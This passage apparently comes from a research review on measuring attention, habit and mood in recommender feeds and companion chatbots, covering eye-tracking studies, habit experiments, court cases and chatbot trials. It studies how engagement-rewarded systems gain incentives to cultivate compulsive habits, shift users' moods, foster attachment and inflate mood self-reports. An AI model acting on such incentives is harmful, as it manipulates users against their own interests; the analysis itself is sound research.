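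The study's design allows for other explanations. Everyone saw the same 30 screens, so the first row may have had more attractive films by chance. Participants also had to choose exactly one film per screen. Those who looked as far as the sixth row had probably seen more films, so any given film was less likely to be their choice. A result produced this way would still contradict the hypothesis, but trust would not explain it.

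de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and Moro (2026), in *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces*, used the same recordings to ask whether a model that predicts clicks well also predicts looks. They fitted one model four times with the same algorithm, changing only the starting guesses. All four versions predicted clicks equally well, with a score of −0.2304, where values closer to zero are better. On a second score that also counted whether each film had been examined, they ranged from −0.74 to −0.90, and a dummy model that ignored the data got −0.97. The condition from Chen and colleagues explains the spread. Each film appeared in the same place for every user, so no film joins two positions and clicks cannot separate looking from relevance.

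De Leon-Martinez and colleagues trained a model on gaze as well as clicks. It scored about −0.74 on the second measure from every starting guess and predicted clicks at least about as well as most of the others. The gaze recordings make attention an observed variable instead of a latent state. The evidence is thin because the dataset contains only 2,387 clicks, and most of the films chosen were chosen only once.

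An estimate from one layout may also be useless in another. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) reviews studies in which people looked mostly at the top left of search results but at the middle of image grids with uneven rows. In the carousel data, participants looked at the first film in the top row on 91% of screens and at the row's title on only 26%, although an existing click model assumes that people read the titles first.

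Webcams might make it practical to repeat such checks for each new layout. *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (2026) tested a webcam tracker with about 500 people and found that the group's average estimate drifted by 0.37 centimetres between two tests, far less than the width of a typical thumbnail. Larger errors for individuals may have cancelled out in that average.

### Watch time in video feeds

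Short-video apps start each video automatically, so there is often no click to record. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) calls click-through rate a misleading proxy for satisfaction in these feeds. Liu (2026), in *Beyond a Scalar*, describes watch time as the feeds' primary engagement signal. In the diagram, seconds of watch time replace clicks.

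This change adds paths from the ranking to the reward that bypass attention. A video can keep playing when nobody is looking, and a long video can collect more seconds than a short one. Someone who watches a ten-second clip to the end generates the same watch time as someone who abandons a one-minute clip after ten seconds. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that watch time does not always reflect interest, and that surveys can reveal interest that watch time, likes and shares all miss. It describes one correction that treats the recorded time as a cut-off version of how long the user would have watched if the video had not ended. That longer time is latent, and it can be inferred from records of finished videos only with an assumption about how interest would have continued.

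*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses data in which 21% of interactions had no watch time and some lasted longer than the video. It interprets the longer interactions as users lingering, but a phone replaying a clip with nobody watching could produce the same record.

A camera could distinguish these cases for a panel of volunteers. *Monitoring Viewer Attention During Online Ads* (2025) trained and tested a detector of whether a viewer is facing the screen, using recordings of participants who were asked to follow a dot around the screen and then to look away. The correct answers were known because participants had been told where to look, which is not the case in ordinary viewing. With such a detector, a platform could estimate how often someone is facing the screen while a video plays, and how that rate varies with the type of video. Liu's model of watch time also improved predictions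 of a separately logged engagement signal, which is evidence that the model captures something general about behaviour but does not establish that anyone was looking.

### Directed and captured attention

Even a perfect record of gaze would not show why a user looked. An analyst could split the attention node into directed attention, which depends on what the user is trying to find, and captured attention, which the design draws through position, movement or autoplay. Habitual checking, which brings people to the feed, is a separate cause. The path criterion flags both attention nodes, because even a user with a firm goal can look only at what the system lists. The split is useful only if someone can estimate the two kinds separately, which would let designers, for example, reward one and not the other.

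To tell whether users direct their attention to an item or the item captures it, researchers need to change one cause and hold the other fixed. Suppose users look at a moving thumbnail on 60% of visits, and researchers then give them a search task in which looking at it doesn't help. The rate should fall to near zero if users had been directing their attention to the thumbnail, and stay near 60% if its movement had captured their attention. To interpret a rate in between, researchers would have to assume that the thumbnail's pull does not depend on what the user is doing. That may be false, since a demanding search could leave less attention for the thumbnail.

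The RecGaze recordings suit this comparison because participants did a search task and a semi-free browsing task as well as free browsing, but Kang and colleagues analysed only the free browsing. The Google study instead kept the questions the same and changed the ranking. The five students who saw the results in reverse order looked at more results than the six who saw the normal order, and the average rank of the results they clicked on was 4.03, compared with 2.66. This suggests that the students' goals directed part of their attention, though the groups were very small.

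An analyst could also predict captured attention from the images alone. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) does something similar for a different purpose, comparing viewers' gaze with a saliency model, which predicts where a video's images will draw the eye. The analyst could classify looks at the predicted locations as captured and the rest as directed. But saliency models learn from recordings of human gaze, so their predictions also include whatever those viewers chose to look at. People often deliberately look for things that also catch the eye, such as faces, and this method would count those looks as captured.

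*WatchLens* (2026) is a platform for varying one part of a video feed's design at a time. In its case study, every user's home feed drew videos at random from five categories, and only the policy for choosing further videos on the watch page differed between groups. The study recorded whether users then continued to another video, returned to the feed or left. The results were consistent with the policy affecting both how long people watched and whether they continued. People might continue because they wanted the next video or because they found it hard to stop. Researchers could ask users on arrival what they came for and how long they meant to stay, then compare the answers with what the users did. It would still be uncertain whether "captured attention" is a single thing that this comparison measures.

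Auditors can also measure users' control over a feed without estimating attention. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) develops measures of reachability, which is how far a user can change the chance of getting a particular recommendation by changing their own ratings. An auditor can compute it by altering the ratings and observing how the system responds, even though the user's true preferences are a hidden variable in the causal graph. High reachability does not rule out captured attention, since a user may be able to change what a feed recommends and still find it hard to stop watching.

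## Habit and compulsive use on engagement-driven platforms

Someone who finds it hard to stop watching a feed tonight may also open it more readily tomorrow. To represent that, the diagram has to cover more than one day and include a node for habit, a latent state that grows with use and makes later use more likely.

### A two-day example

In the simplest such diagram, the decision is which content to show today. Arrows run from content to today's use, from today's use to habit, and from habit to tomorrow's use. The reward is total use over the days counted. The diagram also needs a direct arrow from content to habit, because an hour of one kind of video may create a stronger habit than an hour of another.

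Suppose, with invented numbers, that satisfying content produces 0.60 hours of use today and leaves a habit with probability 0.2. Compulsive content produces 0.50 hours and leaves a habit with probability 0.7. Tomorrow, a user with the habit spends 0.8 hours in the app and a user without it spends 0.4. A system rewarded only for today's use picks the satisfying content. Over two days, the totals are

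$$0.60+(0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.4)=1.08 \;\text{ (satisfying)},$$
$$0.50+(0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.4)=1.18 \;\text{ (compulsive)},$$

so a system rewarded for both days picks the compulsive content.

The two-day system has an instrumental control incentive on habit. If it still showed compulsive content but the user had the habit that satisfying content would have produced, the total would fall from 1.18 to 0.98. The one-day system has no such incentive because its reward doesn't include tomorrow's use, so any habit it creates is a side-effect. The choice switches to compulsive content once tomorrow's use counts for more than half as much as today's. The polarising recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation similarly got fewer clicks early in a session in exchange for more later.

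As with the opinion node, leaving habit out of the diagram would not change the optimal choice. Including it distinguishes people who return out of habit from people who return because the app suits them, but this helps only if someone can tell which people are which.

### Habit or stable liking

Usage records show that people who use an app today are more likely to use it tomorrow. Habit, which economists call state dependence, would explain this. So would stable liking, since people who like the app use it on most days whether or not they used it the day before. In the diagram, stable liking is an effect modifier with arrows to use on both days and no arrow from content.

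Suppose half of all users open an app on any given day. Of those who open it on Monday, 68% open it again on Tuesday, compared with 32% of the rest. Two different explanations fit these percentages exactly. In the first, all users are alike, and opening the app on one day raises the chance of opening it on the next from 32% to 68%. In the second, half the users are fans who open it on 80% of days, the other half open it on 20% of days, and opening it on one day has no effect on whether anyone opens it on the next.

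Data from a third day would distinguish these two models. Among people who opened the app on Monday but not on Tuesday, 32% would open it on Wednesday under the habit model and 50% under the liking model. But this test assumes that habits last one day and tastes never change. If habits fade over weeks and tastes drift, even longer records may not distinguish the models.

An experiment can better separate liking from habit. Suppose researchers pay a random half of the users to stay away on Monday, everyone they pay complies, and the payments then stop. If liking is the explanation, 50% of each group open the app on Tuesday, because randomisation put equal shares of fans in both. If habit is the explanation, only 32% of the paid group do. A difference between the groups after the payments stop is therefore evidence of state dependence.

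### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran an experiment of this kind in the United States in spring and summer 2020. They recruited adults with Android phones through advertisements that did not mention social media or phone use, and the final sample was 1,933 people. Every five seconds, an app recorded which program was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

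A random quarter of participants could earn a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks, up to $150. While the bonus lasted, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Because the groups were chosen at random, a stable liking for the apps can't explain why their use still differed after the bonus ended.

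Participants told Allcott and colleagues that they expected the bonus to have a lasting effect on their use, and their predictions were fairly accurate. But they hardly acted on that knowledge. Someone who foresees a habit and knows that a bonus starts in three weeks has a reason to cut down early, so that the paid weeks are easier. Before the bonus began, participants cut down by about 12% of the amount the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

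The experiment is less clear about what lasted. Besides habit in the everyday sense, Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have learned something during the paid weeks and then forgotten it, or let online friendships lapse and needed time to rebuild them. Tastes may have changed too. State dependence covers all of these, so labeling the node "habit" goes beyond what the experiment established.

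The experiment also varied how much people used the apps, but not the content they saw. It supports the arrows from today's use through habit to tomorrow's use, but not the arrow from content to habit, which changed the choice in the two-day example. To test that arrow, a platform would have to show randomly assigned groups different content for a while, then give everyone the same feed and compare how often each group came back.

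### The estimate of 31 percent

Habits such as exercising or calling one's parents need not be a problem. To find out how much of their phone use participants would have chosen to avoid, Allcott and colleagues let a random 60% of them set daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so participants could not raise it at the moment of temptation. Most could still extend the current day's limit, many of them only after a delay.

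Limits were optional, but 78% of this group had limits tight enough to bind in the last three weeks of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, though about 12 of those minutes moved to other apps on the phone. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limit feature for three weeks. Someone who expects to stick to their plans without help would have little reason to pay for it.

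From these results Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use of the six apps. That figure comes from a model in which past use builds up a stock of habit, $s$, which fades over time:

$$s_{t+1}=\rho\,(s_t+x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is use in one three-week period and $\rho$ is the share that carries over to the next. Each unit of the stock adds $\lambda$ units of use. The bonus effect fades from 56 minutes to 19 and then to 12, which implies that $\rho$ is about 0.30 and $\lambda$ about 1.15. In the long run, each minute of daily use sustains another $\lambda\rho/(1-\rho)$, or about 0.49 minutes, through habit.

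The time limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If they removed all temptation, and the lower use then weakened the habit, which lowered use further, the long-run reduction would be

$$\frac{24.3}{1-0.49}\approx 48 \text{ minutes a day},$$

which is 31% of 153. Without the adjustment for habit, the share would be about 16%.

The calculation assumes that demand responds linearly to price, that the habit stock fades at a constant rate and that participants were in a steady state before the study. It also assumes that people ignore the effect of today's use on tomorrow's habit when deciding how much to use. Their weak response before the bonus makes this plausible. Assuming that limits remove all temptation is cautious, since people could get around them. Most alternative versions of the calculation gave larger estimates.

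If weaker habits amplify the effect of limits, that effect should grow over time. With the model's values for $\rho$ and $\lambda$, it should have reached about 41 minutes a day in the fourth three-week period, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Either could be true, but the mismatch leaves the second half of the 31% with less support than the first.

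### Using return visits to infer utility

Platforms can't pay every user to stay away, so in *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), who worked at Meta, try to separate impulse from benefit using ordinary usage records. They borrow a distinction from psychology between System 1, which is fast and impulsive, and System 2, which is slow and follows long-term goals. Because time spent in a session reflects both systems, they propose looking at when people come back, on the theory that impulse brings people back soon or not at all, while content that served a user's goals has a longer-lasting effect.

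Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. A user's rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\left[\alpha^1_{t'}\beta^1e^{-\beta^1(t-t')}+\alpha^2_{t'}\beta^2e^{-\beta^2(t-t')}\right].$$

This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in the habit model. The constant $\mu$ is a base rate, and the sum runs over past visits. Each visit triggers an expected $\alpha^1$ further visits through impulse and $\alpha^2$ through utility, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. The decay rates $\beta^1$ and $\beta^2$, which are 4 and 1 in most of the simulations, determine how quickly the two effects fade. If the unit of time is a day, these values mean that half of the visits triggered by impulse come within about four hours and half of those triggered by utility within about 17.

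Agarwal and colleagues prove that visit times identify all these quantities under certain conditions. The two decay rates must differ. The items shown must vary enough to reveal the user's response to every feature in the model. For at least one stretch of time, the feed must stay the same whenever the user arrives. Finally, what the user sees must not depend on when they visited before. Many real feeds would break this last condition because they adapt to each visit.

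From visit times alone, the method can separate a fast component from a slow one, but it needs an assumption to tell which is impulse, much as an outside assumption is needed to tell which of two hidden groups is in a low mood. If a compulsive habit brings people back for weeks, the method will count it as utility. In the two-day example, compulsive content leads to more use the next day, so it could get the higher utility score. Agarwal and colleagues state that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, and they cite evidence that long-term retention tends to rise with utility. But in the bonus experiment, past use still had effects more than three weeks after the payments ended, so it is risky to assume that whatever lasts is good for the user. Repeated visits to a chatbot are similarly ambiguous, because they may reflect either usefulness or emotional reliance.

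The tests used synthetic data generated by the model itself. Estimates improved with more data, but those of the user's two sets of preferences had very high errors when the decay rates were equal. A recommender that ranked items by the estimated utility achieved the highest possible utility, while one that ranked by utility and impulse together lost almost half of it when the two conflicted even slightly. The test of decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for a single user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. The paper suggests pooling the records of similar users, which adds the assumption that their impulses and goals are alike.

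### Simulated users with habits and plans

Another approach is to build the two systems into simulated users and see how different recommenders affect them. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, give each user two ways of valuing an action. The habitual value, $Q_{MF}$, comes from the rewards that followed the action in the past. The planned value, $Q_{MB}$, comes from working out where the action is likely to lead. The user combines them as

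$$Q_{MX}=\beta\,Q_{MB}+(1-\beta)\,Q_{MF},$$

where $\beta$ is 1 for someone who always plans and 0 for a pure creature of habit.

These users move between healthy activities, neutral states and social media. A short session, for example, has a 50% chance of becoming a long one, which can have unpleasant after-effects. Livella and colleagues simulated users for whom most content is addictive, users for whom most of it is not, and a mixed group. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each setting and classified each stretch of behaviour as healthy, addicted, balanced or uncertain. "Addicted" here means choosing short-term rewards too often compared with the best long-term policy. The paper does not present it as a diagnosis.

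When the recommender only maximised engagement, most users in the first group became addicted, while those in the second gradually left the platform. The researchers then added a second module. The original module gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The new module gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. Adding the second module reduced addiction, but many users eventually left, which a platform would be unlikely to accept. When both modules learned from every interaction, balanced use became more stable and addiction fell substantially in all groups.

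The result shows that an objective can discourage long sessions without driving everyone away, at least among simulated users who behave as programmed. The recommender doesn't need to know $\beta$ because it responds to what users do. The study's stated limitations include its synthetic data and simplified users.

Measuring how habitual a real person is requires estimating $\beta$, and ordinary choices may reveal little about it. If habit and planning both favour opening the app, the person opens it whatever $\beta$ is. Suppose instead that habit favours opening it by 2 points and planning favours leaving it closed by 1. The person then opens it if $\beta$ is below two-thirds. If habit favoured opening it by 4 points, the threshold would be 0.8. A choice is therefore informative about $\beta$ only when habit and planning disagree, and only to someone who knows how strongly each favours its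 option.

Laboratory tasks deliberately create a conflict between habit and what a person currently values. A person might learn to press a button for a reward, after which the experimenter makes the reward worthless and counts continued pressing as habit. The resulting score is of little use unless people who score high in one session also tend to score high in the next. Suppose the true correlation between habit and compulsive phone use is 0.5, but habit scores from two sessions correlate at only 0.4. Even with a perfect measure of phone use, a study would then find a correlation of about 0.32, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that habit matters little. A reliable score could also mislead if it reflected behavior in the laboratory task but had little to do with phone use.

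### Addiction, habit and heavy use

Whether heavy use is addiction or just habit depends partly on how addiction is defined. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about their experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) use the economists' definition, which requires both habit formation and self-control problems. The DSM-5, psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction and describes it as persistent engagement despite harm, with difficulty controlling it. The manual does not list social media addiction, and researchers still disagree about how to define it.

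Hours of use don't meet either definition, since a person may spend three hours a day on an app, plan to do so and be glad of it. Surveys are a better measure, though the results depend on which question is asked. In the 2020 experiment, 41% of participants reported that they often or always had at least one symptom of more severe addiction, such as trying and failing to cut down. In the same survey, 42% said they used their phone the right amount, and 19% said their phone use made their life worse. People with higher addiction scores also tended to value the time limits more, so the survey answers were consistent with behaviour.

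The effect varies widely around the average. According to the brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, and a single label for heavy users would cover both groups.

The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of lost control. Participants in the bonus group reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. The reductions in use lasted only weeks and the participants were all adults, so the result does not rule out harm from years of use that began in childhood. But this evidence supports "addiction" in the economists' sense better than it supports a clinical diagnosis.

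Allcott and colleagues also distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance to do without it, even though they use it in the moment. A platform could test whether autoplay is addictive by asking users on Sunday whether they want it on for the coming week, then comparing their answers with how long they watch when it is on. In the two-day example, an hour that someone planned adds as much to the reward as an hour they had hoped to avoid.

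### Court findings in 2026

Courts have had to decide such questions about individuals. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, known as K.G.M., who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations for her anxiety and depression. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

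The jury had to decide whether the companies had designed their products carelessly and whether this had harmed her. It did not have to estimate how much of her use came from habit. She testified that she was on social media all day long, and the jury saw internal messages, including one in which an Instagram employee compared the staff to drug pushers. Such messages are evidence of what employees believed about their product, which is more relevant to negligence and malice than to the size of any effect.

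According to Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), one exhibit, which was closer to a measurement than the others, showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. On its own, this figure is ambiguous in the same way as the Monday and Tuesday percentages, because habit could produce it, but so could a strong and stable preference for Instagram or having more friends there.

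The head of Instagram called extreme use problematic but denied that it was addiction, and Meta argued that nobody can attribute a teenager's mental health to a single app (The News, *'Addictive by design'*). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta has since appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Nearly 2,500 plaintiffs have similar claims in the same consolidated proceedings.

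The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case concerned minors' exposure to sexual material and predators, not compulsive use. In 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

Legislators can also regulate a feature without proving what it does to any one person. New York's 2024 SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from giving users under 18 an algorithmically curated feed unless a parent consents. To enforce it, the state has to establish the user's age, the type of feed and whether a parent consented, but not whether the child has a habit.

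## Affect in social feeds and chatbot companions

A person may keep scrolling because a feed has annoyed them, or keep talking to a chatbot because they are lonely. Affect, meaning moods and feelings, can be a node in a diagram of either system. Evidence about it comes from word counts, questionnaires and software designed to recognise emotion.

### Mood and loneliness in the diagrams

The diagram of a feed rewarded for clicks has the same form as the opinion diagram, with the user's later mood in place of influenced opinions. It therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on later mood. Whether the system gains by irritating users or by pleasing them depends on which mood makes them click more, and the diagram doesn't show that.

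A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner. In its diagram, the decision is how to reply and the reward is continued use. Replies affect the user's loneliness and attachment to the chatbot, and both affect whether the user returns. Suppose lonely users return on 70% of days and other users on 40%. A reply that prompts a lonely user to make a friend, and so stop being lonely, would then reduce expected visits by 0.3 a day. If people instead return because the chatbot relieved their loneliness, relieving it increases the reward.

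These incentives depend on the objective. As with habit, the system has an incentive to influence a slowly forming attachment only if the reward covers later visits. Rewarding the system for the amount of use predicted from the user's state before it acts would remove the incentive, as the predicted-clicks redesign did for opinion. Rewarding it for users' reports of their mood keeps the incentive to influence mood and adds one to influence the reports, which a system could improve by asking just after a funny video.

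### The Facebook contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed how much emotional content some users saw. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results for 689,003 people. Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. In one experiment, each positive post had a chance of being left out when a user loaded the feed, and that chance ranged from 10% to 90% depending on the user. A parallel experiment did the same with negative posts. Because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds left out a similar share of posts at random.

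The outcome was the share of emotional words in users' own posts. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and negative words rose by 0.04. Among users who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Posts averaged about 40 words, so the largest effect was roughly one fewer positive word in every 25 posts. No effect exceeded 0.02 standard deviations.

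Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions on Facebook influence people's moods. The main objection is that counting emotion words measures what people express, not what they feel. Users who see little good news may feel the same as before but keep their own good news to themselves because it seems out of place. The experiment could then have changed how users expressed their moods without changing the moods themselves. Suppose 30% of users are in a low mood, and only they write gloomy posts. If 20% of them write one, 6% of all users do. That share would rise to 6.6% if low mood spread to 33% of users, or if mood stayed the same but 22% of the users in a low mood wrote a gloomy post.

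Kramer and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the software's word counts correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being, and that imitation alone can't explain why users wrote more positive words after seeing fewer negative ones. But a correlation found in ordinary conditions may not hold when the feed changes, and tact could explain the increase in positive words as well as mood could. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain as a natural experiment. Rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' messages and of their friends' messages in other cities, where it was not raining. This strengthens the case that expression spreads between friends, but it doesn't answer the objection about feeling.

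The incentive also requires an effect on engagement, which the experiment measured. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 99.7% as many. A system rewarded for how much people write would therefore have had a reason to show emotional posts, especially positive ones. As with Models A and B, the data do not determine whether any of that effect passed through mood.

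The experiment also caused an ethical controversy. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Trials of chatbots have mostly asked people how they feel. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed data from 981 of them. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness (1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). *Investigating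 Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives the team's preregistered questions, which were about the effects of voice and type of conversation.

In the best-known result, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot for longer.

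The randomised comparisons are hard to interpret. The first version of the paper reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the assigned mode also affected that time, which was 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who spent six minutes a day typing may have been keener on the chatbot than someone who spent six minutes talking, so adjusting for time can undo the balance that randomisation created. A later revision reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused the changes over the month.

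*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another outcome from this trial: whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. The share choosing AI changed as follows.

| Assigned conversations | Before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The share choosing a human fell by 10.3 percentage points in the personal group and by 1.5 points in the non-personal group. People were randomly assigned to these groups, but the groups already differed at the start (31.6% versus 20.2%), a gap that chance would rarely produce with about 330 people in each. Only 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled remained in the analysis, so uneven dropout or exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. The researchers adjusted for initial preference, which helps with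 this difference but not with unmeasured ones.

They also found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. This finding is also correlational, because the researchers did not assign how much validation each person received, and people who share more of their problems receive more of it.

### Companions, strangers and word games

In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second, which ran in March and April 2026. Only participants who had initially preferred AI consistently rated it above the human. Whatever their initial preference, though, talking to the AI made participants more likely to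 choose AI next time. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group preferred an AI for future conversations, compared with 45.5% of the human group.

The assignment was not perfectly random, because people who waited three minutes without finding a human partner moved to the AI group. The researchers also excluded about 23% of people in the human group and 11% in the AI group because of dropped connections, technical faults or very short chats. They report that including everyone who had a conversation made little difference. A larger limitation is that participants chose between an AI and a stranger, while most people looking for comfort would turn to someone they know.

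Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the arrow from replies to attachment more directly. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. With it, they made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, whose replies ranged from cold and formal to warm ones that encouraged a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

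After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the relationship-seeking versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment. This difference averaged 6 points and, unlike the gap in engagement, grew over the month. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher. The moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and the warmest put some people off.

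Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This is good evidence against a sizeable average benefit or harm over a month, though not against harm to a few vulnerable people. People assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to politics.

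Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train chatbots on preferences that users express in single interactions, when warmth is most appealing. Training would then favour the warm replies that produce lasting attachment. Since attachment is only a side effect under this objective, checking for an incentive on it would miss the problem.

The arrow from attachment to continued use has weaker support. People who felt sadder when conversations ended were more likely to want AI companionship later, but that is a correlation. The study also set the number of conversations in advance, so it could not show who would have come back voluntarily. Its one behavioural test was whether people spent extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. Overall, 44% did, with no significant average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. People in a separate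 trial, who had talked to the AI only once, were about half as likely to say goodbye, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a control group that didn't use a chatbot, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. They randomly assigned people to chat with a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which companions relieved loneliness for up to a week, and one in which daily texting with a human peer relieved it more. The human pairs in that experiment had briefly met in person, which may account for some of the difference.

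So the trials provide stronger evidence that chatbots affect attachment and stated preference than that they have a lasting effect on loneliness. Studies of voluntary long-term use show worse outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with people. But without random assignment, declining contact with people could also lead them to use companions. The choice of questionnaire matters too, since *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) finds that existing scales of AI dependence do not match whether young adults consider themselves dependent.

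### A recommender rewarded for predicted mood

If engagement gives a feed an incentive to manipulate mood, designers could reward it for improving mood instead. That may be risky if mood is what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a delicate state, one that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They cite the Facebook experiment when discussing such states in users. Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) nevertheless specify a reward for mood in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*.

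One study simulated 1,000 users for 30 days, grouped the daily records by behaviour, and gave each group an emotional label. Frequent interaction with steady viewing was labelled "happy", for example, and a lot of scrolling with little watching was labelled "stressed". A neural network trained to predict the labels was right 98.3% of the time. The simulated users had no moods, so this shows only that the network recovered labels made from the same behavioural records. Mood classes inferred from real people's viewing also need an independent check, because predicting them accurately wouldn't show that they match people's moods.

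To find out what changes mood, Jain and colleagues used an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM. It assumes that each variable is a linear function of its causes plus a random disturbance, that the arrows form no loops, and that the disturbances are independent and do not follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, cause and effect leave different traces in the data. Suppose scrolling, $x$, is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and stress the next day is

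$$y = x + e,$$

where $e$ is also $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Predicting stress from scrolling leaves the error $e$, which is independent of scrolling. The best linear prediction of scrolling from stress is $y/2$, and it leaves the error $x - y/2$. That error is 0 when stress is at either extreme and $+1$ or $-1$ when stress is 0, so it depends on stress. Only the true causal direction leaves an independent error. With normal disturbances both directions would, and the method could not distinguish them.

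With many variables, the algorithm regresses the others on each variable in turn and picks the variable most nearly independent of the residuals. It puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the rest, and repeats the process on them until every variable is ordered. It then estimates the strength of each arrow by regression.

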